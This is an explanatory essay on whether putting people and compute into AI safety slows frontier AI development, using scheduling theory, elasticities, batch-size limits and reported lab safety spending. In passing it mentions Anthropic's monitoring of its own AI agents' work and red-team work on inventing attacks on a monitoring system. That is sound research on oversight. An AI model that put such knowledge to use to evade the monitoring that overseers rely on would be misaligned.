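# Does putting people and compute into AI safety slow frontier AI progress?

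## What would it mean for safety work to slow AI progress?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of their research aims to make models more capable, and a smaller part aims to make them safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) lists the areas of safety research: alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intended), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and testing and evaluation.

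Safety research and capabilities research compete for people and compute. A researcher who studies deception in models is not improving the next training run, and a chip cannot be used for both kinds of work at once. Putting more into safety therefore seems likely to delay a developer's next level of capability, but it is hard to tell by how much. The delay may be small if something other than staff or compute is limiting progress, just as an office that loses a tenth of its staff may still finish a project on time if the project was waiting for a permit.

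The size of the effect began to matter more in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies, including Anthropic, which he heads, to deliberately slow the improvement of capabilities. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, provided developers use it to advance alignment. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk and works at Anthropic, distinguishes safety progress, meaning better knowledge of how to make AI safe, from capability restraint, meaning a decision to hold development back. A developer that moves people and chips into safety is seeking safety progress, but may also slow its capabilities work as an unintended side effect. If that side effect is small, developers can do a good deal of safety work without losing ground to rivals, but they shouldn't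 count on it to provide an extra year. A large side effect would provide some of the time Amodei wants, while making safety work a serious disadvantage in a race.

### What a developer has to work with

Researchers and engineers come up with ideas and build the systems. They test the ideas using chip time, called experiment compute. Final training runs then use the ideas that work to produce a finished model. AI research agents, which are models that write code, launch experiments and read the results, also run on chips. All of this takes calendar time. A developer's R&D compute consists of the compute used for experiments, final training runs and agents. Much of its remaining compute serves customers.

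The agents' share of the research has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks AI's share of the company's AI research. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, which means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), dates the figure to August and reports that it was below 1 percent in February.

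Safety work draws on these inputs unevenly. Alignment experiments, interpretability and evaluations take researchers, agents and experiment compute, but they seldom need as many chips as training a frontier model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic gave safety work's lower need for chips as a reason not to treat that share as a measure of its whole safety effort. Safety work uses calendar time only when another step has to wait for it.

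Whether safety work delays capabilities also depends on where its compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50 percent of all its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. If safety rises to 14.8 percent using compute taken from serving customers, every level of capability arrives on its original date, and customers get less service. If safety rises to 14.3 percent using compute taken from capability research, which falls to 40.7 percent, levels of capability arrive up to 1.17 months later. The starting shares are assumptions, but the contrast does not depend on them. Safety work trades off against speed when it takes people or chips from capability research. The safety share here therefore means the fraction of a developer's research staff or compute that works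 on safety instead of capabilities.

### Rate, delay and release

"Slowing AI progress" can refer to several quantities, and a safety team can change one without changing the others. The rate of progress is how much capability a developer gains per month. A calendar delay is the extra time the developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, such as being able to fully automate software engineering. The release date is the day the public can first use the model.

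A developer's initial slowdown can overstate its eventual delay because its other resources keep growing. Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which lasts 18 months at full speed in his scenario. A developer that halves the share of its compute used for capability research starts at 71 percent of the full-speed pace. If it stayed at that percentage, as it would with a constant stock of chips, it would finish 7.5 months late. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the slowed developer has many more chips by the later stages and finishes in month 22.1, only 4.1 months late. Near the end, his formula puts its pace at about 90 percent of the full-speed developer's pace at the same level of capability.

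Safety work can delay a model's release without delaying progress in capability, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, tests it for two months and releases it in May, while its own researchers use it from March onwards to build the next one. The public waits two months longer, but the next level of capability arrives when it would have anyway. Alternatively, a developer might keep its announced release date but ship a weaker model, which delays capability.

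The relevant measure depends on the concern. Amodei's year or two is a calendar delay before models reach critical levels of capability. Postponing a public release adds to that delay only if work inside the company is also delayed. A company that fears losing customers to a rival will care more about the release date.

### Serial steps, parallel resources and elasticity

A serial step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Parallel resources are people or chips that work at the same time on different tasks, so adding them shortens a project only where there are separate tasks to give them. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need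 several rounds of this before the line runs better, so no number of additional engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

AI research has the same feature. Within a training run, some computations need the output of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments in parallel, but on Trammell's account only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each experiment. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, determines how early a project can finish. Steps outside that chain have some float, meaning they can overrun by a limited amount without delaying the project.

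Most research lies between work that divides perfectly and work that does not divide at all. Economists describe these cases with an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of progress when an input changes by one percent. The elasticity is usually written as an exponent, so if a developer diverts a fraction s of its inputs and the elasticity is ε, research runs at (1 − s)^ε times its old speed. Work that would have taken T months then takes T / (1 − s)^ε months.

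Take work that would have taken 12 months, and divert 10 percent of the inputs for the whole period:

| Elasticity | Speed, compared with before | Time needed | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 12 months | none |
| 0.5 | about 95 percent | about 12.6 months | about 20 days |
| 1 | 90 percent | about 13.3 months | about 40 days |

At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting inputs by 10 percent slows progress by only about 5 percent. Gan uses this value for compute in his baseline, and so does *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The value is a modelling choice, and Gan also tries values from 0.3 to 1. Each input has its own elasticity, so a developer might lose a lot of speed with 10 percent fewer chips and very little with 10 percent fewer researchers, or the other way round. A value that holds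 for a 10 percent cut may not hold for a 50 percent cut, because once a developer has dropped its least useful experiments, it has to drop more useful ones.

### Four candidate answers

Safety work might not slow AI progress if research is limited by steps that must happen one after another. If researchers spend much of the year waiting for runs to finish, a slightly smaller group of them will finish at about the same time. In Trammell's formal model of this idea, effective research input equals either the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets many workers divide a job and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. When that technology is scarcer, a small cut in people or chips changes nothing, and the elasticity is zero. But Trammell thinks that raw inputs have typically been scarcer in the past, and he is concerned with a future in which automation multiplies the number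 of researchers very fast. His argument therefore shows how safety work could leave the pace of progress unchanged, but gives little reason to think that it does so at a developer short of people and chips.

The claim that safety work slows progress, but by less than its share of people and compute, needs weaker assumptions. As a research staff grows, more of its effort goes into coordination and more of its work overlaps, as when two teams produce the same algorithm. The last researcher or chip then adds less than the average one, so moving it to safety slows progress less than proportionally. This can hold even if nobody is idle. But it assumes that the developer gives up something close to its least valuable capability work, which may not be true if its best people are the ones who want to move.

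People who expect a proportional slowdown usually have compute in mind. Testing ideas and training models both require chips, so a developer with 10 percent fewer chips can do 10 percent less of each. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. But a developer that reserves a constant tenth of its chips for safety always has a tenth fewer for capability research, and that smaller supply grows as fast as before. The model therefore does not imply that a 10 percent safety share makes progress 10 percent slower.

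It is also uncertain how far researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, compute and labour come out as substitutes, meaning they can replace each other. In a version that accounts for how large frontier AI models have become, they come out as complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. If they are complements and chips are the scarce one, taking researchers away slows progress only a little, while taking chips away slows it a lot.

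Safety work could also speed up AI progress, because some of it makes models better. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives the early example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. On average, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an original GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The comparison measured how useful the models were to people, not the speed of research, so it shows only that alignment work can improve a model.

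### Three routes from safety work to speed

These seemingly conflicting answers could each be right about a different piece of safety work, because safety work affects the speed of AI progress in more than one way.

Safety work can slow AI progress by taking people and compute from other work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls this a "development tax", which covers researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. The size of the slowdown depends on how many people or chips the safety team takes and how much they would have sped up progress elsewhere.

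Safety work can add a step that others have to wait for. In the same essay, Leike describes aligning a chatbot as a sequence of steps, from collecting prompts through several rounds of training to human evaluation. The sequence took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to get a pretty good model in three months. The figures are for a much earlier generation of models, but they illustrate a delay that the safety share does not measure, since a few people can hold up a large company if everyone needs their result before continuing.

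Safety work can also produce results that help capabilities, as InstructGPT did. Some versions of Gan's model include this effect, so a given amount of safety compute causes less delay in them because part of it also advances capabilities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that writers on AI often call safety measures an "alignment tax", a burden of computation and time that slows development. The term leaves out any gain from safety work, and it groups together two kinds of delay that may differ greatly in size. On the elasticities in the table, a developer that moves a tenth of its inputs into long-term alignment research for a year loses between zero and about 40 days. A developer that makes each new training run wait a month for a safety review loses a month every time if no other useful work can go on meanwhile, even if the review takes only three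 people.

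## How much do frontier developers spend on safety, and could it use more?

A developer that moved a tenth of its staff and compute into safety would be doing a lot of safety work by current standards, since most public figures for 2025 and 2026 are single-digit percentages. Those figures are few and rough, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published full accounts of their safety staff, compute and budgets.

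### Staff

The best-known headcount comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI employs roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

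The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do not develop models, so safety's share of research staff must be higher than its share of all employees. If a third of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, and that third included all the safety staff, safety would account for about 10 percent of technical staff. The real fraction of technical staff is not public, and neither is Olson's counting method, so her figure is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

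*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of publications fell over the years at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. But a commenter on the paper's forum version objected that frontier developers rarely publish work that improves their best models. If so, publication counts overstate safety's share, and a change in what a company chooses to publish can look like a change in what it works on. Job advertisements suggest the opposite pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found the most safety vacancies at Anthropic, while OpenAI's alignment team was not hiring publicly.

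### Compute and money

The only company figure for safety's share of compute is Anthropic's, which EconoTimes reports as 6 percent of R&D compute for 13 to 20 July 2026. A single week can mislead, because a large training run raises total R&D compute and so lowers the safety share even if safety teams have as much compute as before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have released nothing comparable. Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could use them. It says it chose to measure compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

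None of the three companies appears to publish a safety budget either, but the 6 percent allows a rough estimate for Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That total includes serving customers. If between a third and two thirds of it pays for R&D, Anthropic spends between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion a year on safety compute, not counting salaries.

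Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

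### What counts as safety work

A developer's safety share depends heavily on which jobs it counts. These can include alignment research, testing models before release, misuse safeguards (which stop customers from using a model to build weapons or commit crimes) and security (which keeps outsiders from stealing the model). Suppose a company with 1,000 technical staff has 40 people on alignment, 30 on release testing, 50 on misuse safeguards and 80 on security. Counting each group in turn, it could truthfully report a safety share of 4, 7, 12 or 20 percent.

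Compute shares have the same problem. Software that screens customers' requests runs on every request, so its compute use grows with sales. The compute used to monitor a developer's own AI agents grows with the agents' workload. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and pass about 50 of them to human reviewers. Monitoring like this uses a lot of compute and very few people. If a developer counts monitoring as safety, its safety share can rise because it uses more agents, even if it does no more alignment research.

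For the speed of progress, how a developer defines capability work matters more than how it defines safety work, because moving a chip out of capability research slows that research by the same amount whether the chip goes to a safety team or to customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip time of every workload, classify each workload as capabilities or not, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute normally and 20 percent when the company is deliberately slowing down. They expect an error of about 6 percent if companies are trying hard to cheat, even with extra auditing. With an error that size, an outsider could verify a drop from 66 to 20 percent, but could easily miss an increase of two or three points in a safety team's share of compute.

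### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it left out compute OpenAI secured later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2023, about 400,000 a year later, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, it came to about 20,000, which would have been 5 percent of the company's chips at the end of 2024 and just over 1 percent at the end of 2025. The pledge was larger if "secured" included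 chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

By most accounts the team did not get even that. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and criticised the company for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of human-level AI were "being increasingly marginalized". These accounts come largely from people who had left or were unhappy, but they are consistent with one another, and OpenAI has not published usage figures that would contradict them.

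The episode is a reason to treat announced percentages with caution. A pledge is easier to check if the company discloses the total, says whether the percentage applies to future growth, and regularly publishes figures on what is used. OpenAI said its pledge covered only compute it had already secured, but it did not say how much that was or publish regular figures on what the team used.

### The one-third proposal

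Some scientists want a much larger share. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Their category includes robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and work on making society more resilient, so a company could reach a third while spending much less than that on alignment.

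Raising safety's share of R&D compute from 6 percent to a third would be a drastic change for Anthropic. If the R&D total stays fixed and everything outside safety goes to capabilities, capability research would fall from 94 percent of R&D compute to 67 percent, a cut of 29 percent. Anthropic could avoid that cut by taking the compute from customers instead. If R&D and customers each use half of its compute today, customers would lose about two fifths of theirs. Either way, the proposal goes far beyond a typical safety team, and reserving a share of compute for safety would seriously slow progress only if it cut capability research by that much.

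### What required testing costs

Laws on AI safety have required much less. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) estimated the cost of the rules then under discussion in the United States, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The rules would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and, most expensively, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties or attack critical infrastructure.

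Alexander started from two nonprofits that already run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work itself. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add 0.1 percent at the lower end and about 0.03 percent at the upper end. When he asked people who worked at AI companies whether this seemed right, they said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, 1 percent of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for a next round of rules, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips.

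The training cost looks like the weakest number in the estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for research and customers. A single $25 billion training run would take half of that. If a run cost $5 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 0.5 percent of it, and the insiders' larger figure, $250 million at the low end of Alexander's range, would be 5 percent. But $250 million is only 0.5 percent of the whole year's compute spending. Alexander acknowledged that he might be off by a factor of ten.

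His conclusion that testing costs little money still holds after this correction. But a test can delay a release even if it costs almost nothing. His conclusion also doesn't cover alignment research, which none of these laws requires and which accounts for much of what developers voluntarily spend on safety.

### Displacement

The share of a company's resources that goes to safety overstates what capability research loses if some of the safety staff would never have worked on capabilities. Many people go into AI safety because they worry about AI. If their company had no safety team, some would improve its models, but others would work for a nonprofit, a university or a government. When the company hires someone from the second group, its capability work loses only the salary and chips that the company could have spent on someone else.

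Safety work displaces capability work only to the extent that its resources would otherwise have gone to capabilities. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 100 of them on safety, and 40 of those 100 would otherwise have done capability research there. Safety work has then reduced its capability staff from 940 to 900, or by 4.3 percent. The reduction would match the 10 percent safety share only if all 100 would otherwise have worked on capabilities. Nobody has measured what fraction of safety staff would have done so. It is probably high for engineers who build training systems that both safety and capability teams use, and low for people who took the job only because it was about safety.

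The answer also depends on whether the question is about one company or the whole frontier. When Anthropic's safety team hires someone from Google DeepMind's capability team, Anthropic's own capability work loses no one, but the frontier as a whole still slows. Replacing that person can take a while. Fortune reported in 2025 that demand for leading researchers far exceeded supply, and that Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some departing staff to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months. Fortune also wrote that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted top engineers. If that is right, a company that closed its safety teams to free up people for capabilities might lose some of its capability staff.

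Chips are more interchangeable than people, so safety compute usually displaces another use, which may be serving customers. It may displace nothing if the company rents more chips for its safety teams, but renting has become more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the price of an hour of chip time had risen by about 30 percent.

### Can safety research use more?

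A larger safety share is worth its cost only if safety researchers can turn it into progress. There are some signs that they are short of resources. Leike's team wanted more chips than it got, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind have had trouble getting resources. Safety teams are also used to fast growth. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, so a constant 6 percent share gives its safety teams about four times the previous year's budget. Bengio and Hinton want the share raised to a third, between five and six times its present level. At Anthropic's pace, that increase would equal about fifteen months of growth.

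However, developers could use more resources for safety without using them well. Gan finds large benefits from additional safety compute in his model. When a developer takes the compute from customers and uses it early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in a dangerous scenario, and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. But Gan assumes that safety compute builds up knowledge that reduces later risk, and alignment researchers disagree about how much knowledge a given amount of compute produces.

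Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that the scarce resource is serial labour, meaning years of thought in which each step builds on the one before. In his toy model, aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them divide into separate five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones, and 4,000 researchers would be no faster. If human-level AI were 26 years away, work that brought it two years closer would leave too little time for the long pieces, even if that work completed all 900 divisible person-years.

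Soares made up the numbers, so the argument depends on whether alignment contains pieces of work that long. He draws his evidence from the history of science. He thinks it would have been hard to get general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without someone spending years reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often advance when a new generation, trained on the old framework, finds a better one. If alignment needs several rounds of this, hiring more people will not get them done in five years.

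Soares's examples all come from theory, and engineering has often gone much faster when governments put more people on it, as in wartime. People who share his view answer that engineers can divide up a problem only once they know what a solution would look like, and that alignment has not reached that stage. But much of the serial work may be unnecessary if developers can make models safe enough by testing, correcting and monitoring them, without a complete theory of how minds work.

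Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, is more optimistic for a different reason. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that AI systems would become useful for alignment research well before they were catastrophically dangerous. They would suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he expected it to greatly speed up alignment research too. On this view, a "25-year" piece of work would take unaided people that long, but a safety team with plenty of compute to run AI researchers might need far less time.

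Christiano's forecast about usefulness has held up well, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads. The dispute remains open because Soares's long pieces are conceptual, and AI may help least with that part of alignment. It is much harder to tell whether a new theory of alignment is right than whether a new training method made a model better, which shows up in the model's score. People therefore have less to train AI researchers on and less reason to trust their conclusions.

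The two views agree more than they seem to about which work can grow quickly. Soares accepts that many people can share the work of observing how current models behave, and of studying a particular model's internals once good tools exist. The same goes for testing for dangerous abilities and for inventing attacks on a monitoring system, where a thousand mediocre attempts can be useful even if most fail. These kinds of work probably gain most from more staff. Developing methods to supervise models more capable than their supervisors requires repeated training experiments, so that work gains more from chips. Alignment theory needs few chips and is hard to divide, so a developer that tripled its theory group might see little benefit for years. If Soares is right that safety depends on that kind of work, delaying dangerous capabilities would help more than giving safety a larger share of resources.

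## Which steps cannot be shortened by adding people or chips?

According to Soares, some steps in alignment research take the same time however many people work on them. Capability research has such steps too. The more of a model's development time they take up, the less it delays the model to put a given share of people and compute into safety. In the 1950s, engineers planning chemical plants worked out how to find the steps that determine a project's finish date.

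### The critical-path method

At the end of 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to see what he could do about scheduling. Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989) that friends told Walker nothing could be done and that accepting the job was political suicide. He worked with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and they published their method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959).

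Planners first list every job and the jobs that must finish before it can start, and estimate how long each one takes. A computer then works forward through the list to find the earliest date each job can start, which is when its last prerequisite finishes. Next it works backward from the project's end date to find the latest date each job can finish without delaying the project. A job's float is the time between those two dates, minus the time the job takes. Jobs with no float are critical, and they form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish. Kelley called this the "main chain", and the name "critical path" came from the team behind PERT, a scheduling method the US Navy developed at about the same time.

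The first live test was a $10 million chemical plant with 393 jobs and 156 design and delivery items. Only seven deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary scheduling group had missed three of them. About 10 percent of the jobs were critical, and by speeding up only those, DuPont could finish two months earlier for 1 percent more in direct costs. Kelley and Walker thought that a manager without the calculation would have rushed everything, at many times the cost.

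The same reasoning applies in reverse when a developer takes resources away. If a tenth of the jobs determine the end date, the developer can take people from the other nine tenths without moving that date, as long as the resulting delays stay within those jobs' float.

The basic calculation assumes that every job gets the workers it needs, so planners have to check afterwards whether there are enough workers. On one project, the schedule called for 27 mechanics and only eight were available. The planners shifted the jobs that had float, and the critical path grew by about 20 percent. That is a small delay for a 70 percent shortage, but mechanics were only one of several trades. A 70 percent shortage of all workers would presumably have caused a much longer delay.

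### A schedule for an AI model

Suppose a developer builds a new model in five steps. Researchers run experiments to choose a design while another team prepares the training data. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, needs both the design and the data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and testing comes last.

| Step | Length | Earliest start | Float |
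|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 12 weeks | start of project | none |
| Data preparation | 10 weeks | start of project | 2 weeks |
| Pretraining | 14 weeks | after week 12 | none |
| Post-training | 8 weeks | after week 26 | none |
| Testing | 4 weeks | after week 34 | none |

The model is ready after 38 weeks. Suppose each step's speed is proportional to its resources. If the developer moves 10 percent of the data team's resources to safety, data preparation takes 11.1 weeks instead of 10. Pretraining still starts after week 12, so the model is not delayed. If the developer moves 20 percent, data preparation takes 12.5 weeks and the model is half a week late. Moving 10 percent of the chips off pretraining lengthens that step to 15.6 weeks and delays the model by about 1.6 weeks. Taking 10 percent of the resources from every step delays it by 4.2 weeks.

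A safety share of 10 percent can therefore cost anything from nothing to a month, depending on where the developer takes it from.

### Why float protects less than it seems to

Builders have a fair idea of how long it takes to pour a foundation, but researchers are much less sure how long it will take to find a better model design. This uncertainty makes float, the time a task can slip without delaying the whole project, less useful.

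Suppose the experiments take either 10 or 14 weeks with equal probability, and data preparation takes either 8 or 12. The averages are still 12 and 10. Pretraining has to wait for whichever finishes last, so across the four equally likely combinations the average wait is 12.5 weeks, half a week more than planned. If the developer now moves 10 percent of the data team's resources to safety, the average wait rises by a third of a week, to about 12.8 weeks, because data preparation sometimes finishes last. The same cut caused no delay on the fixed schedule. A 20 percent cut adds a full week on average, compared with half a week on the fixed schedule.

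Uncertainty also slightly reduces the delay caused by taking resources from the critical path. On the fixed schedule, taking 10 percent of the experiments' resources delays the project by 1.3 weeks. With uncertain durations the delay is about 1.1 weeks, because the experiments are not always the step holding up the project. *The effects of activity time variance on critical path planning* likewise points out that shortening the critical path may shorten the whole project by a smaller amount.

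The problem grows with the number of branches. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. A project that needs both has a 36 percent chance of being on time, and adding a third such test lowers that to 22 percent. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship project in which 57 earlier tasks fed into a single milestone, although the project's review had listed one risk. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* reports that the error is worst when parallel branches have similar average lengths and vary a lot. This reasonably describes a developer whose teams are all trying to have their improvements ready for the same training run.

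In 1959, Kelley and Walker wanted to extend their method to applied research but could not find a satisfactory way to measure how critical a job is when nobody knows how long it will take. An AI developer is probably safer assuming that every team has some chance of delaying the model. Moving people out of a team with a lot of float then usually adds some expected delay, though only a little.

### Amdahl's law

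The worked schedule treats every step as perfectly divisible, so 10 percent fewer chips always means 90 percent of the speed. In practice, part of each step takes the same time however much the developer spends. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that if a fraction f of a job is serial, even unlimited processors cannot finish it in less than f times the original time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites Amdahl's law as a hard upper bound on what parallel computing can achieve.

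The law also works for taking resources away. If a developer moves a share s of its resources to safety, the serial part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/(1 − s) times as long. The total, as a multiple of the original time, is

f + (1 − f)/(1 − s).

If half the work is serial and the safety share is 10 percent, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/0.9, or 1.056, times as long. That adds about two weeks to a 38-week schedule.

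| Serial fraction | Extra time, 10 percent share | Extra time, 20 percent share | Extra time, one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.25 | 8.3 percent | 18.8 percent | 37.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.6 percent | 12.5 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.75 | 2.8 percent | 6.3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 0.9 | 1.1 percent | 2.5 percent | 5 percent |

When much of the work is serial, diverting resources to safety causes less delay, but it still causes some. If three quarters of the work is serial, giving safety 10 percent of resources adds 2.8 percent to development time. For small cuts in resources, the elasticity is 1 − f, where f is the serial fraction, so it is 0.5 when half the work is serial. The elasticity rises for large cuts because the divisible work takes longer and comes to fill most of the time. With f at one half, it is about 0.67 when the developer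 has given up half its resources.

A large cut in chips can slow a project noticeably even if adding more chips would hardly speed it up. If half the work is serial, doubling the resources reduces the total time by 25 percent, while halving them increases it by 50 percent.

It is also easy to overestimate f, which includes only the time that resources do not affect. Experiments, pretraining, post-training and testing follow one another, but that does not put all 38 weeks in f, because more chips can shorten a step even if it cannot start until the previous one ends.

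### Critical batch size and delays between chips

Pretraining is a long series of small updates to the model's weights. For each update, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how the weights should change. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order, but many chips can share the text in a batch. A developer can therefore use more chips by making batches larger, and the model then needs fewer updates because a larger batch gives a more reliable correction.

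Using more chips to process larger batches speeds up training only up to a point, called the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) explains that beyond this point, the number of updates needed falls much more slowly than the batch grows, so the extra chips mostly repeat work. The paper finds that the number of updates needed at a given batch size depends mainly on how much text the model trains on and hardly at all on the model's size.

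*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size is about 22.91 × D^0.47. Both the batch and D, the total amount of training text, are counted in tokens, or pieces of words. For 152 billion tokens, the largest run in the paper, the formula gives a batch of about 4 million tokens and 37,000 updates. For 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as much text, it gives about 36 million tokens and 420,000 updates. This extends the formula a long way, but it suggests that the serial part of pretraining grows more slowly than the amount of text, with ten times as much text needing only about 3.4 times as many updates.

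Better training methods can also move the limit. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a different way of updating the weights and reached 2 million tokens on a run of that length with almost no loss of quality. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is close to zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run produced a slightly better model with 43 percent fewer updates.

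Each update also includes some waiting. The model's layers must run in order, and chips that share a layer must exchange results before the next layer can start. Adding chips shortens the calculations but not the time a signal takes to travel between chips. Developers do not appear to publish these delays for their largest clusters, but they can be roughly estimated. If the chips exchange results 1,000 times per update and each exchange takes 50 millionths of a second, the waiting adds up to a twentieth of a second per update, or about six hours over 420,000 updates. If the run lasts 14 weeks, each update takes about 20 seconds in total. Even if the delays were ten times longer, they would account for less than three days of the run.

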